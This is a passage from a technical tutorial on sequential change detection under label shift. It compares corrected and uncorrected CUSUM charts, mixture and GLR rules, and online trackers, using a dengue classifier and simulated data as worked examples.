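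In the example, the corrected ratio for a positive call is a weighted average of the ratios for the true classes, 0.625 × 2.27 + 0.375 × 0.46 = 1.59. The ratio for a negative call is a similar average, with weights of 0.136 and 0.864. The information per case is the average of λ log λ over cases from before the change. Because x log x is convex, averaging the ratios first can only lower it.

When the shift is small, the information per case is approximately the squared change in the positive rate divided by twice the variance of a single label. The hard labels therefore keep this share of the label oracle's information:

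J² · p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)).

At p = 0.30 the share is 25%. The Rogan–Gladen correction increased the variance of an estimated class proportion by a factor of 3.9, the reciprocal of that share.

Larger shifts don't improve the ratio by much. In a later paper, *Application of information-percolation method to reconstruction problems on graphs* (2018), Polyanskiy and Wu give an exact formula for the largest share of the divergence that any yes-or-no process can preserve. In terms of sensitivity and specificity, it is

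(√(Se · Sp) − √((1 − Se)(1 − Sp)))².

If the two error rates are equal, this limit is J². For the dengue classifier the limit is 0.276, so the classifier's hard labels can keep at most 27.6% of the information in confirmed diagnoses, whatever the class shares before and after an outbreak. The running example, at 26.8%, is close to that limit.

### What the loss means in cases

By Lorden's law, the corrected chart needs 0.306/0.082 = 3.7 times as many cases as the label oracle to detect the shift when false alarms are very rare. The table gives detection delays calculated with the fuller CUSUM approximations, extended to the uncorrected chart's weights.

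| Mean time to false alarm | True labels | Corrected chart | Uncorrected chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13 | 34 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 69 | 78 |
| 1,000,000 | 38 | 125 | 154 |

With a mean time to false alarm of 500 cases, the corrected chart takes only 2.6 times as long as the label oracle to detect the outbreak. Its steps are smaller and it fluctuates less before the outbreak, so it can use a lower threshold, 3.79 instead of 5.06 on the log scale. The floor at zero also shortens the delay by more cases when the chart climbs slowly. The ratio rises to 3.3 when the mean time to false alarm is a million cases, and approaches 3.7 as that time increases further.

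The correction shortens the detection delay by only about two cases in the first row. The predicted-positive rate during the outbreak, 0.534, is above the uncorrected chart's break-even rate of 0.489, so that chart also rises, though more slowly than it should. Its disadvantage grows as false alarms become rarer, and in the limit it takes 44% longer than the corrected chart to detect the outbreak. A clinic with this classifier and a modest false-alarm target would detect the outbreak almost as quickly if it ignored the errors. With other error rates or class shares, the uncorrected chart can fail badly.

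### When the chart falls during an outbreak

If the clinic's software has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.85, the predicted-positive rate rises from 0.285 to 0.456 in the same outbreak. Both rates are below 0.489, so the uncorrected chart tends to fall even after the outbreak has begun.

It can still raise an alarm, but only if a chance run of positive calls takes it to the threshold. Such runs are more common during the outbreak than before it, but the wait for an alarm grows exponentially with the threshold instead of linearly. The next table uses the chart that moves one level up or down, which has nearly the same break-even rate (0.5) and allows an exact calculation. The last column gives the approximate delay of a corrected chart with the same mean time to false alarm.

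| Alarm level | Mean time to false alarm | Uncorrected delay | Corrected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 369 | 43 | 36 |
| 10 | 38,200 | 226 | 103 |
| 15 | 3.8 million | 750 | 173 |

If the clinic tolerates frequent false alarms, it may never notice the problem. A health authority that monitors hundreds of clinics needs each chart to raise far fewer false alarms, and it would wait several times longer than necessary for an alarm.

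### When the chart rises before anything has changed

The opposite failure occurs when positives are rare. Suppose the true share rises from 1% to 5%, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which gives J = 0.85, much better than the dengue classifier. The uncorrected chart multiplies the evidence by 5 for each positive call and by 0.96 for each negative one, so it rises on average when more than 2.5% of calls are positive. Because the classifier mislabels 5% of negatives as positive, it calls 5.85% of cases positive even before the change, and the chart climbs from the start.

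At a threshold where true labels would give a false alarm about every 490 cases, the uncorrected chart gives one about every 38. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the chart climbs by 0.055 per case before the change and by 0.111 after it. With a high threshold, the detection delay is therefore about half the mean time to false alarm. If the clinic sets the chart to give a false alarm every 500 cases, detecting a fivefold increase takes roughly 250 cases.

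The corrected chart has a k between the two predicted-positive rates, 5.85% and 9.25%, and works normally. It gets 0.0090 nats of information per case, compared with 0.0413 for a chart that uses true labels, so in the long run it needs about 4.6 times as many cases. With a mean time to false alarm of 500, the detection delay is about 119 cases for the corrected chart and 45 for the chart that uses true labels.

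### Inspection errors in factories

Quality engineers dealt with the same problem decades earlier, because human inspectors also pass bad items and reject good ones. Kenneth Case (1980), in *The p Control Chart Under Inspection Error*, studied the p chart, a Shewhart chart that plots the fraction of defective items in each sample. He considered setting its alarm limits either from a target for the true fraction or from the error-prone inspection results. For hard labels, these correspond to using p₀ and q₀, respectively.

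The choice of limit matters a great deal when defects are rare. For samples of 200 items and a target of 1% defective, a limit three standard deviations above the target is 3.1%. An inspector with the error rates of the last example rejects 5.85% of items on average when the process is on target, so about 95% of samples would set off a false alarm. A limit three standard deviations above the inspector's average would be 10.8%. Case also proposed a compensating chart, which brings the chance of an alarm at each true defect rate closer to what the designer intended.

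Researchers later extended this work to other charts. In 2002, Singh, Sayyed and Soni published a CUSUM for a proportion under inspection error. *The Effect of Misclassification Due to Measurement Error on CUSUM Control Charts* (Chakraborty and Khurshid, 2017) cites their paper and studies a related chart. The idea of adjusting a CUSUM for misclassified items is therefore older than the research on label shift.

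Correcting the results before charting them doesn't necessarily help, but Chen and Yang (2022) report simulations in which it did. In *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction*, they in effect apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to each sample's defect rate, then chart an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent samples more weight. With samples of 5 to 20 items and error rates of 1% or 5%, they report that the corrected chart detects an increase faster than an uncorrected chart and about as fast as one that uses the true labels.

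That advantage can't come from the correction. As in a batch test, the correction rescales the statistic and its alarm limit in the same way, so the corrected and uncorrected charts raise the alarm at the same sample if they have the same mean time to false alarm. The correction helps a CUSUM only because it changes k, which this moving-average chart doesn't have.

Chen and Yang also report that their corrected limits match the limits for true labels. But when 5% of items are defective and both error rates are 5%, the corrected defect rate has 2.2 times the variance of the true one, so it would need a higher limit for the same mean time to false alarm. The limits may match because the simulations converted the misclassified rate back to the true rate before generating the data, which would remove the errors the simulations were meant to study.

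Reducing the errors themselves does add information. Ho, Trindade and Quinino (2011) propose a chart based on several independent classifications of each item. If the dengue clinic had three classifiers with the same error rates and independent errors, a majority vote would raise the sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.78 and the specificity from 0.82 to 0.91. The information per case would nearly double, from 0.082 to 0.152 nats. Running the same software again on the same blood counts would add nothing, and different programs using those counts would tend to misclassify the same children.

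### Why specificity matters most when positives are rare

J alone doesn't determine the cost of a classifier's errors. For a small shift, the number of cases that hard labels require for each case with a true label is

1 + Se(1 − Se) / (J²(1 − p)) + Sp(1 − Sp) / (J² p).

The second term comes from missed positives and the third from false positives. Only the third is divided by p, so it grows without limit as positives become rare. With p = 0.01, Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95, the second term is 0.13 and the third is 6.6.

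In a group of 10,000 cases with 100 positives, this classifier finds 90 of the positives and wrongly labels 495 negatives as positive. An increase in true positives must be detected against the random variation in the 495 false positives. Missing 10 of the 100 positives makes the increase slightly smaller but adds almost no variation.

The next table shows the calculated cost of different error rates when the true share rises from 1% to 5%.

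| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Information per case, in nats | Cases needed relative to true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.0371 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.0228 | 1.8 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0109 | 3.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.0096 | 4.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.0090 | 4.6 |

When positives are rare, a classifier that finds 50% of positives and wrongly accepts 1% of negatives is slightly better for detecting label shift than one that finds 90% and wrongly accepts 5%, although its J is much lower. With perfect specificity, the classifier's errors multiply the sample size needed for rare positives by only about 1/Se.

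False positives cause the same difficulty for charts that count the good items between one defect and the next. *Optimal control limits for cumulative count of conforming charts* (2003) looks for limits that allow for inspection errors, since the usual design assumes there are none. With a true defect rate of 1%, defects are 100 items apart on average. An inspector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would report a defect about every 17 items, as if the defect rate were almost 6%.

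Specificity also matters in the dengue example, where positives are common. Evans and G'Sell compare their classifier with a rapid antigen test that has the same 70% sensitivity but about 99% specificity. The test provides 0.167 nats of information per case, twice as much as the classifier's hard labels, so its detection delay is about half as long in the long-run limit.

### Where to cut the scores

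If the software produces scores, the clinic can choose the balance between sensitivity and specificity. For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises Se + Sp is the old class share, p₀.

To see this, suppose the clinic lowers its threshold a little, so that a small fraction m of all children, each with a score of t, become positive calls. Calibration means that a fraction t of them have dengue. The sensitivity therefore rises by mt/p₀ and the specificity falls by m(1 − t)/(1 − p₀). The sum increases as long as

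t/p₀ > (1 − t)/(1 − p₀),

which is the same as t > p₀. The clinic should keep lowering the threshold until it reaches p₀, which is also the neutral score. The dengue classifier's threshold of 0.33 is close to this.

Maximising Se + Sp gives the largest change in the predicted-positive rate, but it may not give the most information. In the earlier example, three groups of children have chances of dengue of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.90, and make up 60%, 20% and 20% of patients before the outbreak. The clinic could call only the highest-risk group positive, or the two highest.

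| Information used | Se | Sp | J | Information per case, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, top group positive | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.571 | 0.122 |
| Hard labels, top two groups positive | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.571 | 0.096 |
| Calibrated scores | – | – | – | 0.135 |

Both thresholds have the same J because the middle group's chance of dengue equals p₀. But calling the middle group positive mixes neutral cases with the strongest evidence for an outbreak. The hard labels lose 29% of the scores' information with that threshold, compared with 10% when the middle group is called negative.

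A simple rule gives the best threshold for information. Let λ₊ and λ₋ be the corrected ratios for a positive and a negative call. Moving a few cases with ratio λ from the negative group to the positive one increases the information per case if

λ > (λ₊ − λ₋) / log(λ₊/λ₋).

The right-hand side is 1.09 in the running example, which corresponds to a score of about 0.35, so the clinic's threshold of 0.33 is nearly right. In the rare-positive example it is 1.25, which corresponds to a score of about 0.07. That score is seven times the class share of 1%, so maximising Se + Sp would put the threshold far too low. The right-hand side changes with the threshold, so the clinic would have to repeat the calculation after each adjustment.

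Even the best threshold discards some information unless the scores take only two values. If the scores follow a bell curve and the clinic puts the threshold in the middle, the hard labels keep 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about a small shift. The clinic would then need about 57% more cases than with the full scores.

### Measuring the rate before the change

The corrected chart's false alarms depend on q₀. The clinic can measure q₀ by running the classifier on old cases, as it would for a batch test. These cases don't need confirmed diagnoses, but they shouldn't be the ones used to train the classifier.

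Counting positive calls to estimate q₀ is also safer than calculating it from p₀, Se and Sp. In the rare-positive example, specificity estimated from 200 confirmed negatives has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, nearly all of which carries over to q₀. Counting positive calls among 5,000 unlabelled cases estimates q₀ with a standard error of 0.3 points.

The clinic needs J to convert between true and predicted shares. To design the chart for a particular rise in dengue, it can set q₁ = q₀ + J(p₁ − p₀). An error in J makes q₁ wrong and slows the alarm somewhat. If the clinic used 0.66 when J was really 0.52, the effective information per case would fall only from 0.082 to 0.076 nats. The clinic could still choose a threshold with the intended mean time to false alarm. It could also choose q₁ directly, without estimating Se or Sp, but then it couldn't say how large an outbreak the chart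 was designed to detect.

An error in q₀ is more serious because it affects every case in the same direction, so it never averages out. Sogandi and Aminnayeri (2019), in *The Effect of Estimation Error on Risk-adjusted Bernoulli GEWMA Control Chart*, warn that estimated parameters can significantly worsen the performance of charts used in healthcare. With 500 old cases, the dengue clinic's estimate of q₀ has a standard error of 2.1 points. If the true rate is one standard error above the estimate, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 500 cases on average gives one about every 310. If the true rate is one standard error below, the chart gives one about every 850.

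The full outbreak raises the predicted-positive rate by 20 points, so the clinic would still detect it. A smaller outbreak, in which the true share rises from 0.30 to 0.40, raises the predicted rate by only 5.2 points. A chart designed for this rise has a break-even rate 2.6 points above the estimated q₀. The true q₀ has about a one in nine chance of being higher than the break-even rate, and if it is, the chart climbs before anything has changed. With 5,000 old cases, the chance is less than one in 10,000.

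Dividing the standard error of q₀ by J expresses it in percentage points of the true share. With 500 old cases, the result is 4.1 points for the dengue classifier, compared with 2.0 points for a baseline of 500 confirmed diagnoses. In the rare-positive example it is 1.2 points, which is more than the original share of 1%. The clinic can't distinguish a rise of that size from an error in its baseline, however many new cases arrive, unless it classifies more cases from before the change.

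## Raising an alarm when the new class mix is unknown

A clinic can measure the share of dengue before an outbreak, but it can't know in advance how far the share will rise. Every chart so far needs a value for p₁, and a wrong guess can make detection much worse. In the earlier example, three groups of children have chances of dengue of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.90. Assuming calibrated scores, the table gives the average change per case in the log of the evidence, in nats, for a chart designed for a small outbreak and one for a large outbreak.

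| Chart designed for | True share rises to 0.40 | True share rises to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ = 0.40 | +0.010 | +0.067 |
| p₁ = 0.68 | −0.055 | +0.135 |

In the large outbreak, the chart designed for 0.40 climbs half as fast as the chart designed for 0.68, so it takes about twice as long to raise an alarm when false alarms are rare. In the small outbreak, the chart designed for 0.68 tends to fall, and only a chance run of high scores would trigger an alarm.

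### Averaging over candidate shares

In 1998 Tze Leung Lai proposed a rule that averages the evidence over many possible values of p₁. The clinic gives each candidate share p a weight w(p), with the weights adding up to 1. For each possible starting case j among the most recent L cases, the rule multiplies the likelihood ratios separately for every candidate and then averages the products. Its statistic is the largest of these averages:

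R = max over j from t − L to t of ∫ λ_p(A_j) · λ_p(A_{j+1}) ⋯ λ_p(A_t) · w(p) dp.

Here t is the latest case, and λ_p(A) is the likelihood ratio of a score A if the share rises to p. Evans and G'Sell adapted the rule to label shift by substituting their formula for λ. Only p differs between candidates, so the clinic can use the same scores for all of them. Methods that estimate λ by comparing two samples would need a new sample and a new estimate for each candidate.

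Suppose the clinic gives equal weight to 0.40 and 0.68, and four children arrive with scores of 0.90, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90. A score of 0.90 has a ratio of 1.29 for the small outbreak and 2.09 for the large one. A score of 0.10 has ratios of 0.90 and 0.64, respectively.

| Change starts at | Product for 0.40 | Product for 0.68 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1.92 | 5.79 | 3.86 |
| Case 2 | 1.50 | 2.78 | 2.14 |
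| Case 3 | 1.65 | 4.35 | 3.00 |
| Case 4 | 1.29 | 2.09 | 1.69 |

The statistic is 3.86, from a change at case 1. The clinic has to multiply the ratios across children for each share before it averages over the two shares. Because λ is linear in p, averaging the two ratios for each child first would give the chart for a share of 0.54.

Unlike in the ordinary CUSUM, a new case can multiply the evidence for different starting points by different factors. If a fifth child also scores 0.90, the average for case 1 grows by a factor of 1.89 and the average for case 4 by 1.78, because the evidence from case 1 onward already favours the larger outbreak more strongly. A starting point with a lower average now could therefore have the highest average later, so the clinic has to keep every starting point within the window, which limits their number.

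With a short list of candidates, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids this problem. It sums the evidence over all starting points, and averaging over the candidates before or after that sum gives the same result. The clinic can therefore run one ordinary chart per candidate and average their values. A threshold of 500 for this averaged value still guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least 500 cases.

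### What the averaging costs

With two equal weights, the average is always at least half of either product. On the log scale, the mixture is therefore at most log 2, or 0.69, behind a chart designed for the correct share. Making up a difference of 0.69 takes about 5 cases in the large outbreak and 67 in the small one. This maximum doesn't depend on the threshold, so it becomes a smaller part of the delay as the threshold is raised to make false alarms rarer. With a continuous weight function, the difference grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases.

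This is why the choice of weights matters little in theory. Xie and colleagues report that mixtures reach the shortest possible delay, in the limit of rare false alarms, for practically any weight function. But the weights must include shares close to the true one, which matters in practice. In their dengue study, Evans and G'Sell mixed over shares from 0.60 to 0.80, which corresponds to dengue becoming 3.5 to 9 times as common in the population. Their mixture was about as fast as a chart given the true share of 0.68. But in the three-group example, every chart designed for a share in that range falls on average if the true share rises only to 0.40, so their mixture would fall too.

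### Choosing the window and the threshold

Lai limited the chance of a false alarm within any L successive cases to α. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025), a review of Lai's work, gives the threshold on the log scale as log(2L/α). When nothing has changed, the mixture for any one starting point has at most a 1 in H chance of ever reaching the threshold H. An alarm within a given stretch of L cases must come from one of about 2L starting points, those in the stretch and those in the L cases before it. Their chances add up to at most 2L/H, which equals α when H = 2L/α.

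With L = 200 and α = 0.01, the threshold is 10.6. The two-candidate mixture would reach it about 84 cases into the large outbreak. In the small outbreak, a full window of 200 cases contains only about 2 nats of evidence, so the alarm would probably not sound for a long time. Extending the window to 2,000 cases provides about 21 nats and raises the threshold only to 12.9. A long window therefore adds little delay, although it requires more computation.

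### Using the best-fitting share

A clinic could use whichever share best fits the recent cases instead of averaging. This is the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR). In the four-child example, the GLR would be 5.79 if the only candidates were 0.40 and 0.68, and 9.0 if the clinic allowed any share up to 100%.

The false alarms of a GLR chart are harder to control because the share is fitted to the data already observed. Before the outbreak, 30% of children have dengue. If a single confirmed diagnosis is positive, the best-fitting share is 100% and the ratio is 1/0.30 = 3.33. If it is negative, the best-fitting share is 0% and the ratio is 1/0.70 = 1.43. The average is 0.30 × 3.33 + 0.70 × 1.43 = 2, whereas the ratio for any fixed share averages 1. With the best-fitting share, the product of the ratios averages 4.7 for ten diagnoses and about 13 for 100.

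Lorden's proof that a threshold of 500 gives an average of at least 500 cases between false alarms requires the likelihood ratio to average 1 when the class mix hasn't changed, so it doesn't apply to GLR. With a short list of candidate mixes, the GLR is the highest of several ordinary CUSUMs, and multiplying the threshold by the number of candidates restores the guarantee. With a continuous range of candidates, the clinic usually has to find the threshold by simulation.

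*Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* credits Lai with proving that both the mixture and the GLR, when limited to a window, are optimal in the limit of rare false alarms. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) describes a method that takes less computation. It estimates the new parameter from a sliding window, much shorter than the one the GLR needs, and uses the estimate in a CUSUM. As long as the estimate comes only from earlier cases, the ratio for the next case still averages 1 before the change. The method requires a known minimum distance between the old distribution and any new one, so the clinic would have to choose the smallest outbreak worth detecting.

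### Designing for the least favourable share

Once the clinic has made that decision, it could also keep the ordinary CUSUM and design it for the hardest case. Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn studied this approach in 2011. If only shares of 0.40 or more matter, the hardest case is 0.40. A larger outbreak produces more high scores, which raise the chart faster, so its average delay is at most the average delay at 0.40.

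The chart is still a simple running total with an ordinary threshold, but it climbs at only half the possible speed when the share rises to 0.68, as the first table shows. A clinic that mostly expects large outbreaks would do better with a mixture.

### Does the mixture still work with estimated scores?

The theorem about estimated scores assumed that the clinic knew p₁. Theorem 2 in the 2021 preprint by Evans and G'Sell covers the mixture. Let T be the time until the alarm with the true likelihood ratios, and T̂ the time with ratios from a classifier trained on m labelled cases. Both mixtures use the same weights, window and threshold. The theorem says that

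E(T̂) → E(T) as m grows,

both before and after the change. It makes these assumptions:

- The candidate shares lie in a range that excludes 0% and 100%.
- The largest error in the estimated ratio shrinks to zero over all candidate shares and over a set of inputs that can be made to include almost every case.
- The ideal mixture's average time to an alarm varies continuously with the threshold.

The second assumption requires more than a small average error, because a classifier could be accurate on average and still be badly wrong for a few kinds of patient. Hard labels don't meet the third assumption, because they limit the chart to a set of possible values, so its average alarm time jumps as the threshold changes.

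The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't tell the clinic how much another 1,000 labelled cases would help. The earlier proof wrote the average wait as an equation in the chart's current value, which is impossible for a statistic that can't be updated from its current value alone. Evans and G'Sell instead compare the two charts over a long but finite stretch of cases:

1. They choose the stretch so long that alarms after its end contribute almost nothing to either average.
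2. Within the stretch, small errors in the ratios can change the statistic only slightly, because each product contains a limited number of ratios.
3. If the two statistics always differ by less than ε, the estimated chart's alarm falls between the alarms that the ideal chart would give at thresholds H − ε and H + ε. Continuity makes the averages of those two times almost equal.

The second step is very pessimistic. With p₀ = 0.30, a single ratio can be as large as 3.33, and the proof allows for a window in which every ratio is that large. For a window of 50 cases, the proof guarantees that the two statistics stay within 1 of each other only if the errors are below about 10⁻²⁷. The theorem is therefore useful for checking that the method is consistent, but not for choosing a training set. It also compares the method only with the ideal mixture, so it leaves out any delay caused by not knowing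 p₁.

### Two priors and what each one protects

The weights look like a Bayesian prior on the new share, and a clinic can choose them that way. But the rule is only partly Bayesian, because it uses the change time that best fits the data, while Shiryaev's rule averages over a prior on the change time.

A wrong prior on the change time invalidates the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose the clinic uses Shiryaev's rule with the earlier settings, which assume one outbreak per 100 cases and raise an alarm when the probability of an outbreak reaches 95%. If outbreaks actually come once in 1,000 cases, about a third of the alarms will be false instead of at most 5%, because the chart runs ten times as long on average before an outbreak begins.

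A wrong prior on the new share can delay or prevent detection, but it can't cause more false alarms than the threshold allows. Before the outbreak, the ratio for every candidate share averages 1, so their weighted average does too, whatever the weights. Giving the true share a weight of 1% instead of 50% would lower the mixture by at most log 50, or 3.9, on the log scale. Detection could fail entirely if no share near the true one had any weight.

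A fully Bayesian clinic would put priors on both. Its 95% probability would then be reliable only if both priors were right, and Shiryaev's rule would no longer be optimal. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that when the share before the change is also unknown, the current probability of a change no longer summarises everything relevant in the past, so the best rule isn't a fixed cut-off on that probability. In 1981 Zacks and Barzily proposed a rule for yes-or-no data that looks only two steps ahead. In 2010 Lai and Xing kept the fixed cut-off but considered only recent change times, and proved that this is asymptotically as good as the best Bayesian rule when changes are rare.

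### Tracking the share instead of raising an alarm

Other methods update an estimate of the class shares after each case or batch and never declare a change. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) traces this approach to work by Wu and colleagues in 2021. Wu's group tried online gradient descent, which adjusts the classifier's assumed class mix a little at a time, and Follow the History, which averages past estimates of the mix. In 2023 Baby and colleagues treated the problem as online regression, which predicts a changing quantity from noisy readings. They proved optimal bounds on dynamic regret, the extra loss compared with making the best choice at every moment.

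Hu and Barria start from the expectation-maximisation loop for batches and add a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over possible class mixes. With two classes, it has one parameter for each class, α₊ and α₋, which act roughly like counts of imaginary earlier cases. Each new case changes the estimate in three steps:

1. Adjust the new score to the current estimate p, and blend it into a running value S, using a weight γ for the new score.
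2. Set the new estimate to p = (α₊ − 1 + S) / (α₊ + α₋ − 1).
3. Reset the parameters to match the new estimate, with α₊ = c · p / max(p, 1 − p) and α₋ = c · (1 − p) / max(p, 1 − p).

The constant c determines the speed. A large c is like a long memory, so each case moves the estimate only slightly.

The published rule has two problems. Step 1 blends the new score with the true label of the previous case, which an unlabelled stream doesn't provide. Standard online EM would use the previous value of S instead. The subtraction in step 2 also pushes the estimate away from an even split. If the true share, the current estimate and S are all 0.68, the estimate should not change, but it rises by 0.36/(α₊ + α₋ − 1). A larger c slows this drift, but it slows learning from the data just as much. The experiments presumably used a variant of the rule, since their streams had no labels.

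They used image classifiers trained on data in which some classes were much rarer than others. Each test set had a different class mix, and they averaged the results over 100 random draws. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated mixes, where 0 is a perfect match. It covers test sets in which the most common class appeared about 50 times as often as the rarest. The CIFAR-100 results are for the mildest imbalance in the training data.

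| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| EM on the whole batch | 0.109 | 1.584 |
| Confusion matrix on the whole batch | 0.069 | 0.351 |
| Dirichlet method on the whole batch | 0.053 | 0.180 |
| Dirichlet method, one case at a time | 0.082 | 0.224 |

Processing one case at a time made the Dirichlet method less accurate, but it still beat the two older methods on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it converged after about 1,500 to 2,000 images, and on ImageNet, which has far more classes, it took 10,000 or more. Every run had a single new mix that stayed fixed, and all the competing methods worked on batches. The experiments therefore test how well the method converges, but not how well it follows a changing mix or compares with the earlier online methods.

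### What a tracker and an alarm each provide

Leaving out the subtraction in step 2, and using only the newest score, gives a simple tracker:

p ← p + η (s′ − p),

where s′ is the adjusted score and η is a small step size. The dengue classifier's hard labels, converted to scores of 0.625 and 0.136, show how it would behave. With η = 0.02, the estimate covers half of the rise from 0.30 to 0.68 in roughly 130 cases. On ordinary days, it varies around 0.30 with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. Reducing η to 0.005 halves that variation but makes the response four times slower. The corrected chart, with a false alarm every 500 cases on average, detects the same outbreak after about 34.

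The chart is faster because it tests for one kind of change and adds up all the evidence since that change most likely began, while the tracker gradually gives old cases less weight. The chart also has a known mean time to false alarm. The tracker's is unknown unless the clinic adds a threshold and calibrates it, and until then a rise from 30% to 38% could be an outbreak or noise.

The tracker provides a current estimate of dengue's share, which the clinic needs to adjust each child's score once dengue has become more common. The tracker works without a value for p₁, and it can follow a share that rises slowly, falls again or changes several times. An alarm, by contrast, sounds once and then has to be restarted with a new baseline. Tartakovsky and colleagues warn that a false or late alarm at one stage can make later ones less reliable.

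Lai, Liu and Xing combined the two approaches in 2009. Their model lets the share change repeatedly and calculates a probability for each possible time of the most recent change. It averages the estimates for those times to track the share, and raises an alarm if the total probability of a recent change is high enough. For hard labels, this estimates the predicted-positive rate, which the clinic can convert to a true share with the Rogan–Gladen formula. A later version keeps only a limited number of possible change times, so the work per case doesn't grow. The model needs priors on how often changes happen and how large they are, and its probability of a change is only as reliable as those priors.

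## Tests on simulated data and on dengue patients

The delays in the clinic examples so far come from formulas. Evans and G'Sell measured delays, first on simulated data and then on the records of children with fever. In the main experiments, they set every alarm so that its mean time to false alarm was about 500 cases.

### Two simulated classes

Each simulated case has two inputs. For negative cases, the inputs are independent normal variables, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For positive cases, the means are 1.5 and the variance is 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. The share of positives rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

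The score-based CUSUM takes its scores from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), whose assumption of equal variances and correlations is true only in the first setting. Evans and G'Sell compared this chart with four other kinds of alarm:

- **The optimal chart** is a CUSUM that uses the exact likelihood ratio of the inputs.
- **Density-ratio estimation** is a CUSUM whose ratio comes from uLSIF, one of the general methods that compare the training data with a version resampled to the new class share.
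- **Repeated tests** are the change point model of Ross and Adams, applied either to the LDA scores or to each case's distance from the training data.
- **Nearest neighbours** links each case in a window of 200 to its five most similar cases. After a change, fewer links connect early cases with late ones.

The table gives the average detection delays. Where there are two numbers, the first is for 200 training cases and the second for 5,000.

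| Alarm | Variance 1 | Variance 2 | Variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal chart | 29.0 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Score-based CUSUM | 28.8, 28.8 | 34.3, 34.0 | 41.9, 41.9 |
| Density-ratio estimation | 33.8, 31.5 | 49.0, 38.8 | 164, 54.2 |
| Repeated tests on scores | 46.9, 32.6 | 61.2, 38.1 | 74.6, 51.2 |
| Repeated tests on distances | 51.5, 33.7 | 69.5, 41.7 | 94.8, 58.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | at least 155 | at least 168 | at least 176 |

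When LDA's assumption is true, the score-based chart is as fast as the optimal one, since the difference of 0.2 cases is within the sampling error. When the positives have a variance of 4, the score-based chart takes 25% longer than the optimal one. More training data doesn't help, because the remaining delay comes from the false assumption. With two inputs, LDA has to estimate only seven numbers besides the class share, and 200 cases are enough for that.

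LDA's scores can only rise in one direction, from the typical negative towards the typical positive, but positives with a variance of 4 are spread out on all sides. A case with both inputs at −3 has a 94% chance of being positive, because negatives almost never fall that far from 0, yet LDA gives it a score below 1%. The correct likelihood ratio for this case is about 1.7, which is strong evidence for the change, but the chart uses 0.5.

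Density-ratio estimation is slower because it has to learn the whole ratio from data. It is also erratic with small samples. Its delay of 164 has a standard error of 47, compared with 1.4 for the score-based chart in the same setting.

Extra training data also helps the repeated tests detect a shift sooner in all three settings, because they compare new cases with the training cases, and a larger baseline makes a shift easier to see. With 5,000 training cases and equal variances, testing the scores took only 13% longer to detect the shift than the score-based CUSUM. That is a good result for a method that doesn't need to know the new class share, since the score-based and density-ratio charts used its true value, 0.7.

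Nearest neighbours makes the fewest assumptions and was by far the slowest to detect the shift. Its delays are lower bounds because the simulation stopped after a fixed number of cases. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Evans and G'Sell published in 2020, the method still hadn't raised an alarm 300 cases after the change in 44% of runs, even in the easiest setting.

### How far "optimal" is from the true labels

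The input oracle is the optimal chart in these simulations, but a label oracle, which uses the true labels, would detect the shift faster. When the share rises from 0.4 to 0.7, true labels provide 0.184 nats per case, and the CUSUM formulas give a delay of about 20 cases.

The same formulas also work for the input oracle. With equal variances, numerical integration gives 0.108 nats per case, and the predicted delay is 29.0, the same as in the simulation. Overlap between the classes therefore adds about nine cases to the delay here, and the score-based chart adds no more.

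The 2020 simulations show how quickly the extra delay from not having labels grows as the classes overlap more. They use equal variances, a starting share of 0.4 and a mean time to false alarm of 1,500 cases. The class means differ by 1.5 or 0.5 on both inputs. The label oracle's calculated delays don't depend on the overlap.

| New share of positives | Label oracle | Input oracle, means differ by 1.5 | Input oracle, means differ by 0.5 |
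|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45 | 68 | 212 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 180 | 458 |
| 0.7 | 26 | 39 | 133 |

The input oracle takes about 1.5 times as long as the label oracle to detect the shift when the means are well separated, and 3.6 to 5.2 times as long when they are close. In all six settings, a chart that used estimated score distributions was within about 3% of the input oracle. An alarm can therefore look nearly perfect when compared with "optimal" even though it needs five times as many cases as a monitor with true labels.

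### The dengue patients

The real data come from Tuan and colleagues, who enrolled 5,729 children at seven hospitals in southern Vietnam between October 2010 and December 2012. Each child had been ill for less than 72 hours, and a doctor considered dengue a possible diagnosis. Of the 5,707 children in the analysis, 1,692 (29.6%) had confirmed dengue. Evans and G'Sell instead report 5,720 patients from three hospitals.

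Evans and G'Sell trained their classifier on 1,000 of these patients and kept the other 4,720 for the simulated outbreaks. The classifier is a logistic regression that allows curved effects, with eight inputs: age, body mass index, temperature, vomiting, skin bleeding, white blood cell count, platelet count and the proportion of red cells in the blood.

The simulated outbreak used patients drawn at random from the 4,720, with 30% dengue cases before the change and 68% after it. This corresponds to the fivefold increase in dengue cases in the running example, which is similar to Hanoi's increases in 2009 and 2015. A larger outbreak would be easier to detect. Kaohsiung in Taiwan had a 15-fold increase in 2014, which by the same calculation would raise the share from 30% to 87%.

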